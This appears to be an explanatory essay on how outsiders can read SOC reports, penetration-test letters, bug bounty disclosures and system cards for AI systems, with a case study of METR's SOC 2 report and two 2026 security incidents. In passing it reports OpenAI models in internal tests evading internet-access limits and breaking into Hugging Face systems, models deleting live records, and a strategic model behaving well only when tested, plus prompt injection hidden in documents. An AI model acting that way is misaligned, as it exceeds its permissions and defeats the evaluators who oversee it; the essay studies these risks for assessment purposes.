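# What outsiders can learn from redacted summaries of paid AI security assessments

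## The four kinds of document and who reads them

An AI security assessment examines an AI system, or the company that runs it, for weaknesses. Companies that build or deploy AI hire assessors, who may be accountants, security-testing firms, freelance researchers or organisations that specialise in evaluating models. The assessor normally gives the company a full report, with methods, evidence and every finding. Outsiders, such as a bank deciding whether to offer its customers a chatbot, the bank's insurer, a regulator or a journalist, usually work from a shorter summary. Sometimes the company has also removed passages from that summary (redaction).

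Most documents that outsiders can get are of four kinds: SOC 2 reports by accountants, letters confirming that a penetration test took place, disclosures from bug bounty programmes, and the system cards that AI developers publish with new models.

### From the contract to the public page

OpenAI has published more than most companies about what happens between hiring an assessor and releasing a summary. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how it works with outside organisations that test models before release. OpenAI invites the assessor and offers payment, in money or in credits for using its models. Some assessors decline payment, and no payment depends on the results. The assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then provides access to a model, by default in the form meant for the public. When it thinks the question requires it, OpenAI also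 provides a version that answers harmful requests.

Whoever controls access and timing has a good deal of control over an assessment's scope, meaning the systems, dates and kinds of risk it covers. Developers ordinarily have this control. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce a meaningful result, with the developer deciding when that is. In security testing, the parties similarly settle "rules of engagement", the detailed guidelines and constraints for a test, before it starts, and the US standards agency NIST (2008) offers a template for them.

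Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI printed, confidential information includes the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement. The assessor may publish for research or education, but only after submitting the text to OpenAI and getting written approval. If the model is still unreleased, its outputs and anything the assessor discovered by using it are also confidential. OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons for the review. The public gets a summary in the system card and, in some cases, a longer piece by the assessor.

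One example is the June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. It also listed what OpenAI had supplied, including the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR is unusual in that, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies give it access and tokens (in effect, usage credits). The approval step need not distort anything. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions to an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5, had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But readers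 know to ask about approval only because METR disclosed it.

### What each document is

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an accountant's report on the controls a company uses to protect a service, such as who can log in to what, how staff approve changes and what happens after a breach. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the description is fair and the controls work, the auditor's opinion on that assertion, and the auditor's tests with their results. The company partly sets the standard it is judged by, since the auditor judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments. Where a company relies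 on another supplier, management may choose a "carve-out" method, which keeps that supplier's controls out of the examination. This can leave a large gap in the report on a product built on another company's cloud or model.

A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period. The accounting firm RSM draws this distinction for SOC 1, the related report on financial controls, and it applies to SOC 2 as well. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers one platform, one subject (security) and one day, 1 August 2025. The latest Type 2 report listed on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers four of the five subjects. It leaves out processing integrity, which is roughly whether a system's processing is complete and accurate.

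Access to such a report is restricted. OpenAI makes its own available to authenticated users of the portal. The software company Salesforce offers its customers an earlier OpenAI report, and the terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page treat the document as a trade secret. A reader may use it only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company, and may not pass it to a third party, such as the company's insurer, without OpenAI's written consent. Those terms give journalists no access.

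Everyone else can read the SOC 3 report, which Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* page describes as a short, public version of the SOC 2 Type 2 report. It contains management's assertion and the auditor's opinion on whether that assertion is fair. The AICPA, the accountants' body that created both formats, explains in *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023) that SOC 3 reports can circulate freely because they carry less detail. They omit the auditor's tests and results, so a reader cannot tell which controls were tested or whether any failed.

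In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its systems within an agreed time and scope. The full report tells the security team how the testers got in and how to keep them out. For third parties, the tester writes an attestation letter. Packetlabs' *What is a Penetration Testing Letter of Attestation?* describes this as a concise confirmation of who tested what, when and by which method, with a general statement of the outcome such as "High-risk findings remediated". Packetlabs sells these tests, so its account of the letter's value calls for some caution, but its list of contents is useful. Actual letters can contain even less. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* page for OpenAI lists a test that ran from 11 to 15 December 2023 and warns that the document has no details of vulnerabilities or findings. The page refers readers who want an outside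 view of how OpenAI fixes flaws to the SOC 2 report, which is confidential.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying flaw. OpenAI, for example, pays according to the flaw's severity and impact, and promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. The disclosure is whatever the finder or the company publishes afterwards, such as a write-up or a notice, and many reports never lead to one. A disclosure can describe a single flaw in far more detail than an attestation letter would, yet give the reader no idea how many people searched or what else they found.

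A system card is the document in which an AI developer reports the tests, risks and safeguards of a model it releases. It has no fixed form. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 shorter "model cards" from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They counted 947 different section names, and information on usage alone appeared under 97 labels. When they scored 50 models, they found the largest gaps in safety-critical subjects, especially deceptive behaviour. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that system cards often omit outside evaluators' methods and sometimes their names, which makes it hard for readers to ask the evaluators about their work.

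| Document | Who writes it | Who pays | Who may read it | Main question | Normally left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm; management supplies the description and assertion | The company examined | Customers, partners and regulators who know the system, usually under confidentiality terms | Are the controls well designed and, in Type 2, did they work over the period? | How the AI model behaves; systems and suppliers outside the scope |
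| SOC 3 report | The same parties | The company examined | Anyone | Does the auditor accept management's claim that the controls worked? | The tests and their results |
| Attestation letter | The testing firm | The company tested | Whoever the company sends it to | Did an independent test take place, when, and on what? | The flaws and how the testers exploited them |
| Bug bounty disclosure | The finder, the company or both | The company, through the reward | Anyone, after publication | What was this flaw, and has the company fixed it? | Undisclosed reports; how thoroughly anyone searched |
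| System card | The AI developer, sometimes with material from outside testers | The developer; some outside testers take no fee | Anyone | What can the model do, what went wrong in tests, and which safeguards apply? | Detailed methods and raw results; most of the company's ordinary IT security |

### Three ways a deployed system can do harm

The documents are hard to compare because they are about different dangers. One is compromised data or infrastructure, which could happen to any software company. In the bank chatbot example, an intruder might get into the supplier's database and copy customers' conversations, including account numbers.

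The intruder might instead target the model rather than the database. A stranger could hide an instruction in a document that the chatbot will read, causing it to send out another customer's details. A fraudster could also use the model to write convincing letters to pensioners. In both cases the harm comes from manipulating or misusing the model, and every server may be working as intended.

A model can also cause harm without an attacker. The bank gives the model permission to tidy up its records, and the model deletes live ones. Brundage and colleagues use the permanent deletion of critical files as an example of unintended behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger case, in which OpenAI models under internal test got around limits on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had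 a failure of model behaviour, while Hugging Face had compromised infrastructure. An insurer could not have learned what OpenAI's models were likely to do by reading about Hugging Face's controls.

This division follows Brundage and colleagues fairly closely. They checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of AI failures, and found that the categories covered every case that involved both a frontier model and very significant harm. They also include a category they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Of the four kinds of document, only the system card has an obvious place for it.

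SOC 2 reports and conventional penetration tests deal mainly with data and infrastructure. A company can hold a clean SOC 2 report from a sound audit while its chatbot follows any instruction a stranger hides in a PDF. System cards are most informative about misuse and the model's own behaviour. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessments of AI pay comparatively little attention to how the organisation manages risk. Bug bounties cover whatever the programme's rules include. A buyer who collects all four documents may still find that some risks are missing, for example data poisoning, where someone plants corrupted examples in the material a model learns from. Because poisoning is partly a break-in and partly a fault in the model, each assessor could reasonably think it was another's job to check for it.

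### Why the full reports stay private

The most straightforward reason to withhold a full report is that it can help an attacker. A penetration-test report may contain network layouts, internal addresses and working instructions for getting in. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about insiders, since an employee who knows exactly how the company monitors its staff knows what to avoid. It adds a newer worry, that a misbehaving AI system might read the published material. The reason for withholding is strong until the company fixes a flaw and weaker afterwards, though a network layout can stay useful to an intruder for years.

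Trade secrets are the next reason, and they are claimed for a wider range of material. Charnock and colleagues point out that a close look at a developer can expose its training methods, which competitors would like to have. The terms on Salesforce's page treat an entire SOC 2 report as a trade secret, which seems harder to justify.

Full reports also take expertise to read. The SOC 2 format limits its audience to people who understand the system, how it interacts with other parties and which risks the controls address, because other readers can misjudge how serious a list of failed tests is. This risk better justifies explaining a report than withholding it, since an insurer or a newspaper can hire an expert.

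Companies also have less public-spirited motives for leaving things out. Charnock and colleagues mention reputational and legal risk, including the chance that a court will compel disclosure of documents once a company has shared them. They also expect pressure to drop near misses from summaries because nobody was harmed, even when they revealed an important weakness. Outsiders usually can't tell which motive led to an omission. Delaney and colleagues want companies to explain what they leave out, because a deliberate omission otherwise looks the same as a gap in the testing.

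Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more in various respects. But they argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable AI systems, meaning trust that matches how safe the systems are, because too many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and too many need an expert to interpret them. Yet if companies keep these details private, the public is left with companies "checking their own homework", and Brundage and colleagues grant that outsiders are right to be sceptical of this. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where self-certification and deference to the manufacturer let commercial pressure override safety concerns.

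They propose an independent auditor who would see the confidential material and publish a conclusion, along with a grade for how much assurance it provides. They acknowledge the difficulty that the company under audit would usually also be paying the auditor. The full report would still go to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Customers, insurers and researchers would get a standardised public summary and the auditor's statement that the company's account of the findings is fair.

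## How far a favourable summary should change a reader's estimate

Suppose the bank from the earlier example receives a letter stating that an outside firm tested the chatbot and found no serious weakness. The bank should now lower its estimate of the probability that the chatbot has one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. To use it, the bank must estimate how likely a serious weakness was before the letter arrived, and how often systems with and without such a weakness get a letter like this.

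Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of comparable systems have a serious weakness. Assessors sometimes raise false alarms, so only 90% of sound systems get a clean report. They also sometimes miss weaknesses, so 30% of weak systems get one too. Among 1,000 systems, 200 are weak, and 60 of those get clean reports. The other 800 are sound, and 720 of those get clean reports. So 60 of the 780 clean reports belong to weak systems, and a clean report should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a system is weak from 20% to 7.7%.

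If a sound system has a 90% chance of receiving a clean report and an unsound one has a 30% chance, the likelihood ratio is 3. A clean report therefore triples the odds that the system is sound, so a bank that started at 4 to 1 would move to 12 to 1. The same ratio applies to readers who start with other estimates. An insurer who initially put the chance of an unsound system at 50% would lower it to 25%.

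The value of a favourable summary depends mostly on how rarely weak systems pass. If sound systems always passed, the bank's estimate of the chance that the system is weak would fall only from 7.7% to 7.0%. If weak systems passed 10% of the time instead of 30%, it would fall to 2.7%. The bank could not learn this rate from anything on Packetlabs' list of what an attestation letter contains.

The table changes the circumstances behind the same clean report.

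| Circumstances | Sound systems that get a clean report | Weak systems that get one | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a serious weakness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor, all weaknesses in scope | 90% | 30% | 3 | 7.7% |
| Half of the weaknesses lie outside the scope | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| The company may try three assessors and publish one clean result | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1.5 | 14.1% |
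| A lenient assessor | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 18.2% |
| The tester issues the letter whatever it found | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

A system whose weakness lies outside the scope passes as often as a sound one, so the weak systems' pass rate doubles in the second row. A better assessor would help little, because even one who caught every weakness in scope would leave the bank's estimate at 11.1%.

In the third row, a weak system fails with all three assessors only 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about two thirds of weak systems get at least one clean result to publish. If the company had to publish all three results, the chance of a weakness would be 0.9% if all were clean and 80% if one was clean and two were failures. A bank that sees a single clean letter can't tell which case applies. The calculation assumes that the assessors work independently. If they all use the same tools and miss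 the same flaws, extra attempts gain the company little. The problems also add up, so with three attempts and half of the weaknesses out of scope, the estimate falls only to 17.2%.

AI companies already pick the best of several results on leaderboards. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. The site's policy let some developers publish only the score they preferred. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so the gap was noise. A company that enters many variants can therefore choose the luckiest. Many of the researchers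 work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than security, but a company that hires several penetration testers could also publish only the most favourable result.

The last row of the table describes a letter that confirms only that a test took place. If the tester would have written the same letter after finding severe problems, the bank should keep its estimate at 20%. It might lower the estimate slightly if it thinks careful companies commission more tests, but that is evidence about the company's habits rather than the tester's findings.

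### What "no findings" proves

Some summaries give a count, such as 300 attempts and no successes, which allows a more exact calculation. If each attempt has a chance p of exposing a failure, the chance of n clean attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and give it for samples above 30.

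Suppose a tester hides instructions in 300 documents and the bank's chatbot follows none of them. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If strangers then send the chatbot 100,000 such documents in a year, the test result is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate to estimate failures in use. The tester would need 300,000 attempts without a failure to lower the bound to one in 100,000.

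The 1% upper bound is also a poor best guess of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with everything already known. If the insurer starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its expected rate after 300 clean attempts is 1 in 302, so pricing the policy at 1% would roughly triple its estimate of losses. An insurer with claims data from similar chatbots has a much better starting point than that assumption.

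The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Tests of AI models often break both conditions. Three hundred attempts might consist of ten prompts repeated thirty times each, which is good evidence about those ten prompts but weak evidence about an eleventh. Running each prompt only once is also a problem, because a model can answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs even at temperature zero, the setting that should make answers most repeatable. It concludes that three or fewer samples per prompt cannot establish how reliable a model is.

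Rare failures matter more as use grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that in many cases a supposedly safe model's harmful outputs are rare but would still occur at deployment scale. Developers can use their existing test data to forecast such failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a given bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to about a thousand times the tested volume. A summary that reports only "no failures" leaves out the probabilities an outsider would need to make such a forecast.

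Attackers are a harder problem than scale. The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate over attempts like those in the test. An average of 1% could mean that 99 phrasings never work and one works every time. An attacker who finds that one will keep using it and may post it online, after which the failure rate depends on how many people copy it. The stress-testing method that multiplies queries by failure rate explicitly leaves out adaptive and adversarial behaviour, so the true number could exceed the bank's figure of 1,000 if the strangers learn from their failed attempts.

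A model can also behave differently in tests than in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned model and, if satisfied, deploys a second copy. A well-designed test keeps the model from telling which situation it is in. If a strategic model can tell, it may comply during the test even if it would misbehave once deployed. A clean record is then equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not change the reader's estimate, however many trials of the same kind are run.

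The same number of failures on a task with several steps can be compatible with very different risks. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a published test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each tried each of four stages of a task ten times and failed every time. From each model's forty failures, they calculated how many tries at individual stages a deployed model could have before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the limit is 169 tries, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, because the model needs four successes in a row. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10, because the four successes can come at any point.

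Both results assume that a deployed model never does better at a stage than it did from the prepared starting points in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption. They also show that multiplying the success rates of the stages can give too low a figure when successes share a hidden cause. If some lucky circumstance makes every stage easy in 10% of campaigns, multiplying gives a 1% chance of passing two stages in a row, but the true chance is 10%.

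### What silence implies

Many companies publish no result, and according to an economic argument known as unravelling, readers should assume the worst about them. In a simple example, every company has an assessor's grade from 1 to 10, with equal numbers at each grade, and may either publish it or stay quiet. If readers assume that quiet companies have the average grade, 5.5, every company with a 6 or better gains by publishing. The remaining quiet companies average 3, so the 4s and 5s publish as well. This continues until only companies with a grade of 1 have no reason to publish. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

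In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who earns commission and has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of the data but cannot falsify it. If buyers would underrate the product, he can disclose everything, so no product ends up underrated. Buyers are right on average, so if they underrate no product, they cannot overrate any either. Buyers therefore learn everything that matters to the purchase.

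In the bank's example, 220 of the 1,000 systems don't get a clean report, and 140 of those are weak. If every company had exactly one report and could publish it at no cost, the bank should estimate a 64% chance that the system of a company that publishes nothing has a serious weakness.

Milgrom's assumption that sellers do not falsify information holds fairly well for AI assessments, since a customer can ask the firm that signed a letter whether it is genuine. His assumption that disclosure is free holds less well, because a full report can help attackers. Milgrom also assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He calls this assumption extreme, and it fails most clearly here, because no outsider can verify such a statement from an AI developer.

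He also describes a case similar to a system card, in which buyers can take in only some of the results. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that every missing result is no better than the worst one reported. This is a sensible way to read a selective list of test scores. But unlike the buyers in his model, readers of system cards often don't know how many tests were run or how to compare the results on a common scale.

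Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. Suppose that only half of the 1,000 companies commissioned an assessment, and that those with sound and weak systems were equally likely to do so. The silent group would then contain 110 companies hiding a bad report and 500 with no report at all. Of these 610 companies, 170 have weak systems, so the bank should put the chance that a silent company's system is weak at 28%. If the bank knew the company had a bad report, it would put the chance at 64%, so the company benefits from the bank's uncertainty. A company that can withdraw from an assessment without public notice keeps this benefit.

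Under one disclosure option that Charnock and colleagues discuss, assessors would announce that a review took place, naming the developer, the purpose and the dates, but publish no findings. If assessors make this announcement whatever they find, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, but it does establish that findings exist. If the developer is free to publish them and doesn't, the bank has reason to move its estimate from 28% towards 64%. If the rules keep every developer's findings private, silence is uninformative.

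Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, but many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. When asked, senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. They therefore seem to have withheld bad news partly because they expected receivers to be too trusting.

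An insurer with hundreds of claims gets feedback that might correct this mistake, but a bank that buys one chatbot gets very little. If the bank treats a company's silence as uninformative and keeps its estimate at 20%, its error is modest when only half of the companies have reports and large when all of them do. Professional buyers may be more suspicious than people playing a simple game, but it would be unwise to assume so.

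### When the assessor or the company chooses what to reveal

An assessor that sets its own disclosure rule may prefer to reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, shows that a certifier with no competitors can do best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with an average of $50, and buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless. If the certificate shows only that the seller bought one, every certified product sells for $50, and the certifier can charge every seller nearly that much because they could sell nothing without it. If the certificate gave the true value, the owner of a $10 product would pay at most $10 for it, so a fee near $50 would drive the weaker sellers away.

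The result depends on a monopoly certifier, sellers who know the quality of their products, and quality that is fixed. In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose the quality of their products. The certifier then gives buyers better information and sellers a reason to raise quality, although quality remains lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. The certifier may reveal all or only part of what it knows, depending on how it charges.

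AI assessments fit Lizzeri's model only loosely. Accounting firms and penetration testers have competitors, companies can fix their flaws, and METR takes no fee. Assessors also often don't control disclosure. The AICPA sets the SOC formats, and OpenAI must approve what its outside testers publish. In the model, competition among assessors can lead to fuller disclosure, but it may not in practice if companies choose and pay their assessors. Still, according to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, do typically keep the exact test results confidential.

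A model in which the seller picks the test is closer to how AI companies buy assessments. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) describes a seller who doesn't yet know the quality of its product and privately chooses a test. The test may produce a result that the seller can prove to buyers, or nothing usable. Nobody can verify that a test produced nothing, so a seller with a bad result can claim that its test produced nothing. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller publishes the result.

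The seller ends up choosing the test for which a withheld result would lower buyers' estimate the most. Suppose buyers expected test A, but would lower their estimate further if they knew a seller had taken test B and withheld the result. A seller could then secretly take B, publish a good result, and withhold a bad one, and buyers would lower their estimate only as much as they would for A. The seller has no reason to switch tests only when buyers already expect the one for which a withheld result would lower their estimate the most.

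This pressure pushes sellers towards more reliable and more informative tests when these cost no more. But sellers gain nothing from fine distinctions among results they would publish anyway. Merging a narrow pass and an excellent score into a single "pass" does not change what buyers infer when a seller publishes nothing, so sellers will use a pass/fail test if it is cheaper. They also set the pass mark too low. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a seller would set it at the value buyers already assign to products with no published result, so a pass shows only that the product is better than that. A regulator who raised the minimum standard would make the result more informative. The lenient assessor in the table, who passes 80% of weak systems, roughly illustrates the low standard.

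The model's assumptions that the choice of test is private and that excuses for silence can't be verified both fit AI assessments well. Other assumptions are doubtful. Developers usually know something about their systems before an outsider arrives, because they run their own tests. Buyers in the model draw the correct conclusion from silence, but many players in the experiment by Jin and colleagues did not. Publishing a result in the model also reveals which test was used, whereas system cards often omit the outside evaluators' methods.

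DeMarzo and colleagues also consider sellers who know something about their quality in advance. Those with good news choose harder tests to set themselves apart. So a company's choice of a hard test can itself be evidence in its favour, if the summary describes the test well enough for a reader to see that it was hard.

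## A complete SOC 2 report compared with later security incidents at METR

Outsiders can rarely compare a SOC 2 report with what later went wrong, because few companies publish their reports. METR has published all 40 pages of its own, and in August 2026 it described two security incidents from earlier that year. For each incident, a reader can check what a badge, a short summary and the full report would have revealed beforehand. Two incidents at one organisation are too few to establish how often SOC 2 reports miss security problems.

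The auditor, a Tampa firm called Insight Assurance, judged METR's controls as they stood on 1 August 2025 and signed its report on 16 December. An attacker stole a METR key in March 2026, and in May METR faced a longer campaign against its public systems. Both incidents came well after the date the auditor assessed.

METR has a lot to protect for an organisation of about 30 people, because AI developers give it access to unreleased models. A developer deciding whether to trust METR with such a model is in roughly the same position as the bank choosing a chatbot.

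### What the 40 pages contain

The report opens with a three-page letter giving the opinion of the auditor, Insight Assurance. It concludes that METR's description matches the system METR had designed and put in place. It also concludes that METR's controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would meet its security commitments, provided that the controls actually worked on 1 August and that Amazon, which hosts the system, did its part. The auditor gives no opinion on whether either condition was met. The letter therefore amounts to a judgment that METR had a sound plan. The auditor also warns that people can make mistakes, get around controls or let them slip as circumstances change.

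The next part is management's assertion, a single page in which METR makes the same two claims about itself, with the same conditions, "to the best of our knowledge and belief". METR is also responsible for writing the system description, choosing which of the five SOC 2 subjects to include (it chose only security) and identifying the risks. The auditor starts from this work and checks it.

The 13-page system description covers the Production Inspect Action Platform, which METR uses to run AI models through tests and store the results. It lists METR's software, staff roles, types of data and procedures, such as installing critical security patches within three days. One short passage defines the scope, which includes the data stores, the machinery that runs the tests, a proxy service for reaching models, "the web viewer" and the handling of passwords and keys ("secrets management"). It excludes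 "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts", as well as anything that supports the platform only indirectly. METR does not define "developer sandbox", but the term normally means a place where staff can try things out without touching the live system.

METR used the carve-out method for Amazon, so the auditor did not examine Amazon's controls. The description makes Amazon responsible for guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware, and METR lists no control of its own for the criterion on physical access. METR reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report every year, and an outsider would need to read that report too to check this part of the system. The exclusion seems to have mattered little here, because although the March attacker broke into a rented Amazon server, the fault was in the software running on it.

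At the end of the description, METR says that since 1 August it had switched its main testing software from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action, and that its services to users had suffered no significant incidents. Someone who opened the report in June 2026, after both attacks, would still have found the statement about incidents. It was out of date by then, though not false, because it could only cover the period up to the signing in December.

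The last 18 pages are tables that match METR's controls to the 33 criteria for security. They contain 144 entries but only about 65 different controls, because one control can serve several criteria. For example, continuous scanning for vulnerabilities appears eight times. The controls range from background checks on new staff to quarterly reviews of who has access to what. Most entries are very general. One reads, "The company uses firewalls and configures them to prevent unauthorized access," without specifying what the firewalls block.

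The description lists regular penetration tests of the live system among METR's security commitments, but none of the controls in the tables mentions penetration testing. METR may still have run the tests. In a public summary of its security measures dated 17 February 2026, METR wrote that it carries out security testing and audits at least once a year. But the auditor's opinion on the listed controls provides no evidence about penetration tests, so a developer who cares about them would have to ask for the results separately.

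The auditor's letter ends by restricting use of the report to METR, current and prospective users of the platform, certain business partners and their advisers, and regulators who understand the system. METR published the report anyway, so people outside the auditor's intended audience, such as journalists, can read it. Its publication also makes it harder to argue that a whole SOC 2 report has to be a trade secret. The report names much of METR's security software, but nothing in METR's account of the incidents suggests that the attackers used the report.

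### What a SOC 3 report would remove

METR could not have obtained a SOC 3 report from this examination. According to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a SOC 3 report includes an opinion on whether the controls worked, which a Type 1 examination does not provide. Readers can still work out what a SOC 3-style summary would have kept.

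| Part | METR's Type 1 report | A Type 2 report | A SOC 3 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | On the description and the design of controls, on one date | Also on whether the controls worked over a period | On the design and working of controls over a period, in a shorter letter |
| Management's assertion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System description | 13 pages | Yes, in full | Much shorter |
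| List of controls | 18 pages | Yes | No |
| Auditor's tests and results | No | Yes | No |

METR's full SOC 2 report contains no tests or results, which are what people usually complain that SOC 3 reports leave out. A SOC 3 version would instead lose the list of controls and most of the description. *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*, from the accounting firm Withum, advises that even the shortened description should give only limited detail about controls. The scope sentence about developer sandboxes may or may not survive that edit. Companies have little reason to dwell on exclusions in a document that, according to Linford & Co's *SOC 3 Reports*, they typically use to market themselves to prospective customers.

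### The stolen key

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the internet, behind a Google login. But the application was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI from plain-language instructions) and had a flaw that silently disabled the login, so anyone could get in for several days. METR (2026) suspects that the attacker was looking through newly registered websites for names connected with AI.

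The attacker then asked an agent on the server for its API key, a code that lets software use a model and charges the use to an account. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run models on METR's account and used up credits worth about $600,000. A model developer had given METR the credits, so METR did not lose that sum in cash.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner. It regularly runs very large tests, so heavy use and error messages about usage limits looked normal. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. Because the credits were free, there was no bill to alert anyone, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key. The damage was limited because the key only gave access to publicly available models and the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the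 attacker had got any further.

The server was probably outside the scope of the SOC 2 report, because it was the researcher's own and was not part of the live platform. But METR does not define "developer sandbox" in the report, and its account of the incident does not discuss the SOC 2 scope. It is less clear whether the key was in scope. It belonged to a METR account, and secrets management was in scope, but METR doesn't explain whether the key had ever been in the system that the auditor examined. The application also seems to have been new in March, seven months after the examination date. The theft is therefore not evidence that Insight Assurance misjudged the design of METR's controls.

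Someone who saw only a SOC 2 badge would have had no warning of the later incidents and might have been falsely reassured. METR mentioned its "SOC 2 Type I certification" in its February summary, but that phrase does not indicate that the examination covered one platform on one date. A reader could easily have assumed that it covered every key METR's staff used.

A summary in the SOC 3 style would have named the platform, so a careful reader would have known that the opinion did not cover everything METR did. But unless the summary kept the scope sentence, the reader would have had no particular reason to think about researchers' own servers. METR's February summary was quite informative but had the same limitation. It described strong login requirements, approved devices and several layers of protection around access to models, but did not mention keys that staff might copy onto their own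 machines. The theft happened only weeks later.

A reader of the full report could have identified the gap but not predicted the theft. METR had excluded developer sandboxes from the report's scope, and none of its listed controls covered METR keys on personal servers or spending limits. An AI developer about to give METR a large amount of free credits could have asked which keys researchers could use outside the platform, and who would notice if use of one rose sharply. After the theft, METR introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online, tightened its rules on keeping METR keys on outside machines, and added spending alerts where it could.

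If the server was out of scope, a different kind of examination might have been more useful. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a SOC for Cybersecurity examination generally covers the whole organisation's security programme rather than one system, and anyone may read the report. The organisation can still narrow the scope, but an examination of all of METR would have been more likely to consider what researchers did with its keys.

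### The exposed database

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and possibly access to the most advanced models. METR saw them try passwords stolen from other sites, send deceptive messages to staff and scan newly launched services, with AI agents doing much of the searching for weaknesses.

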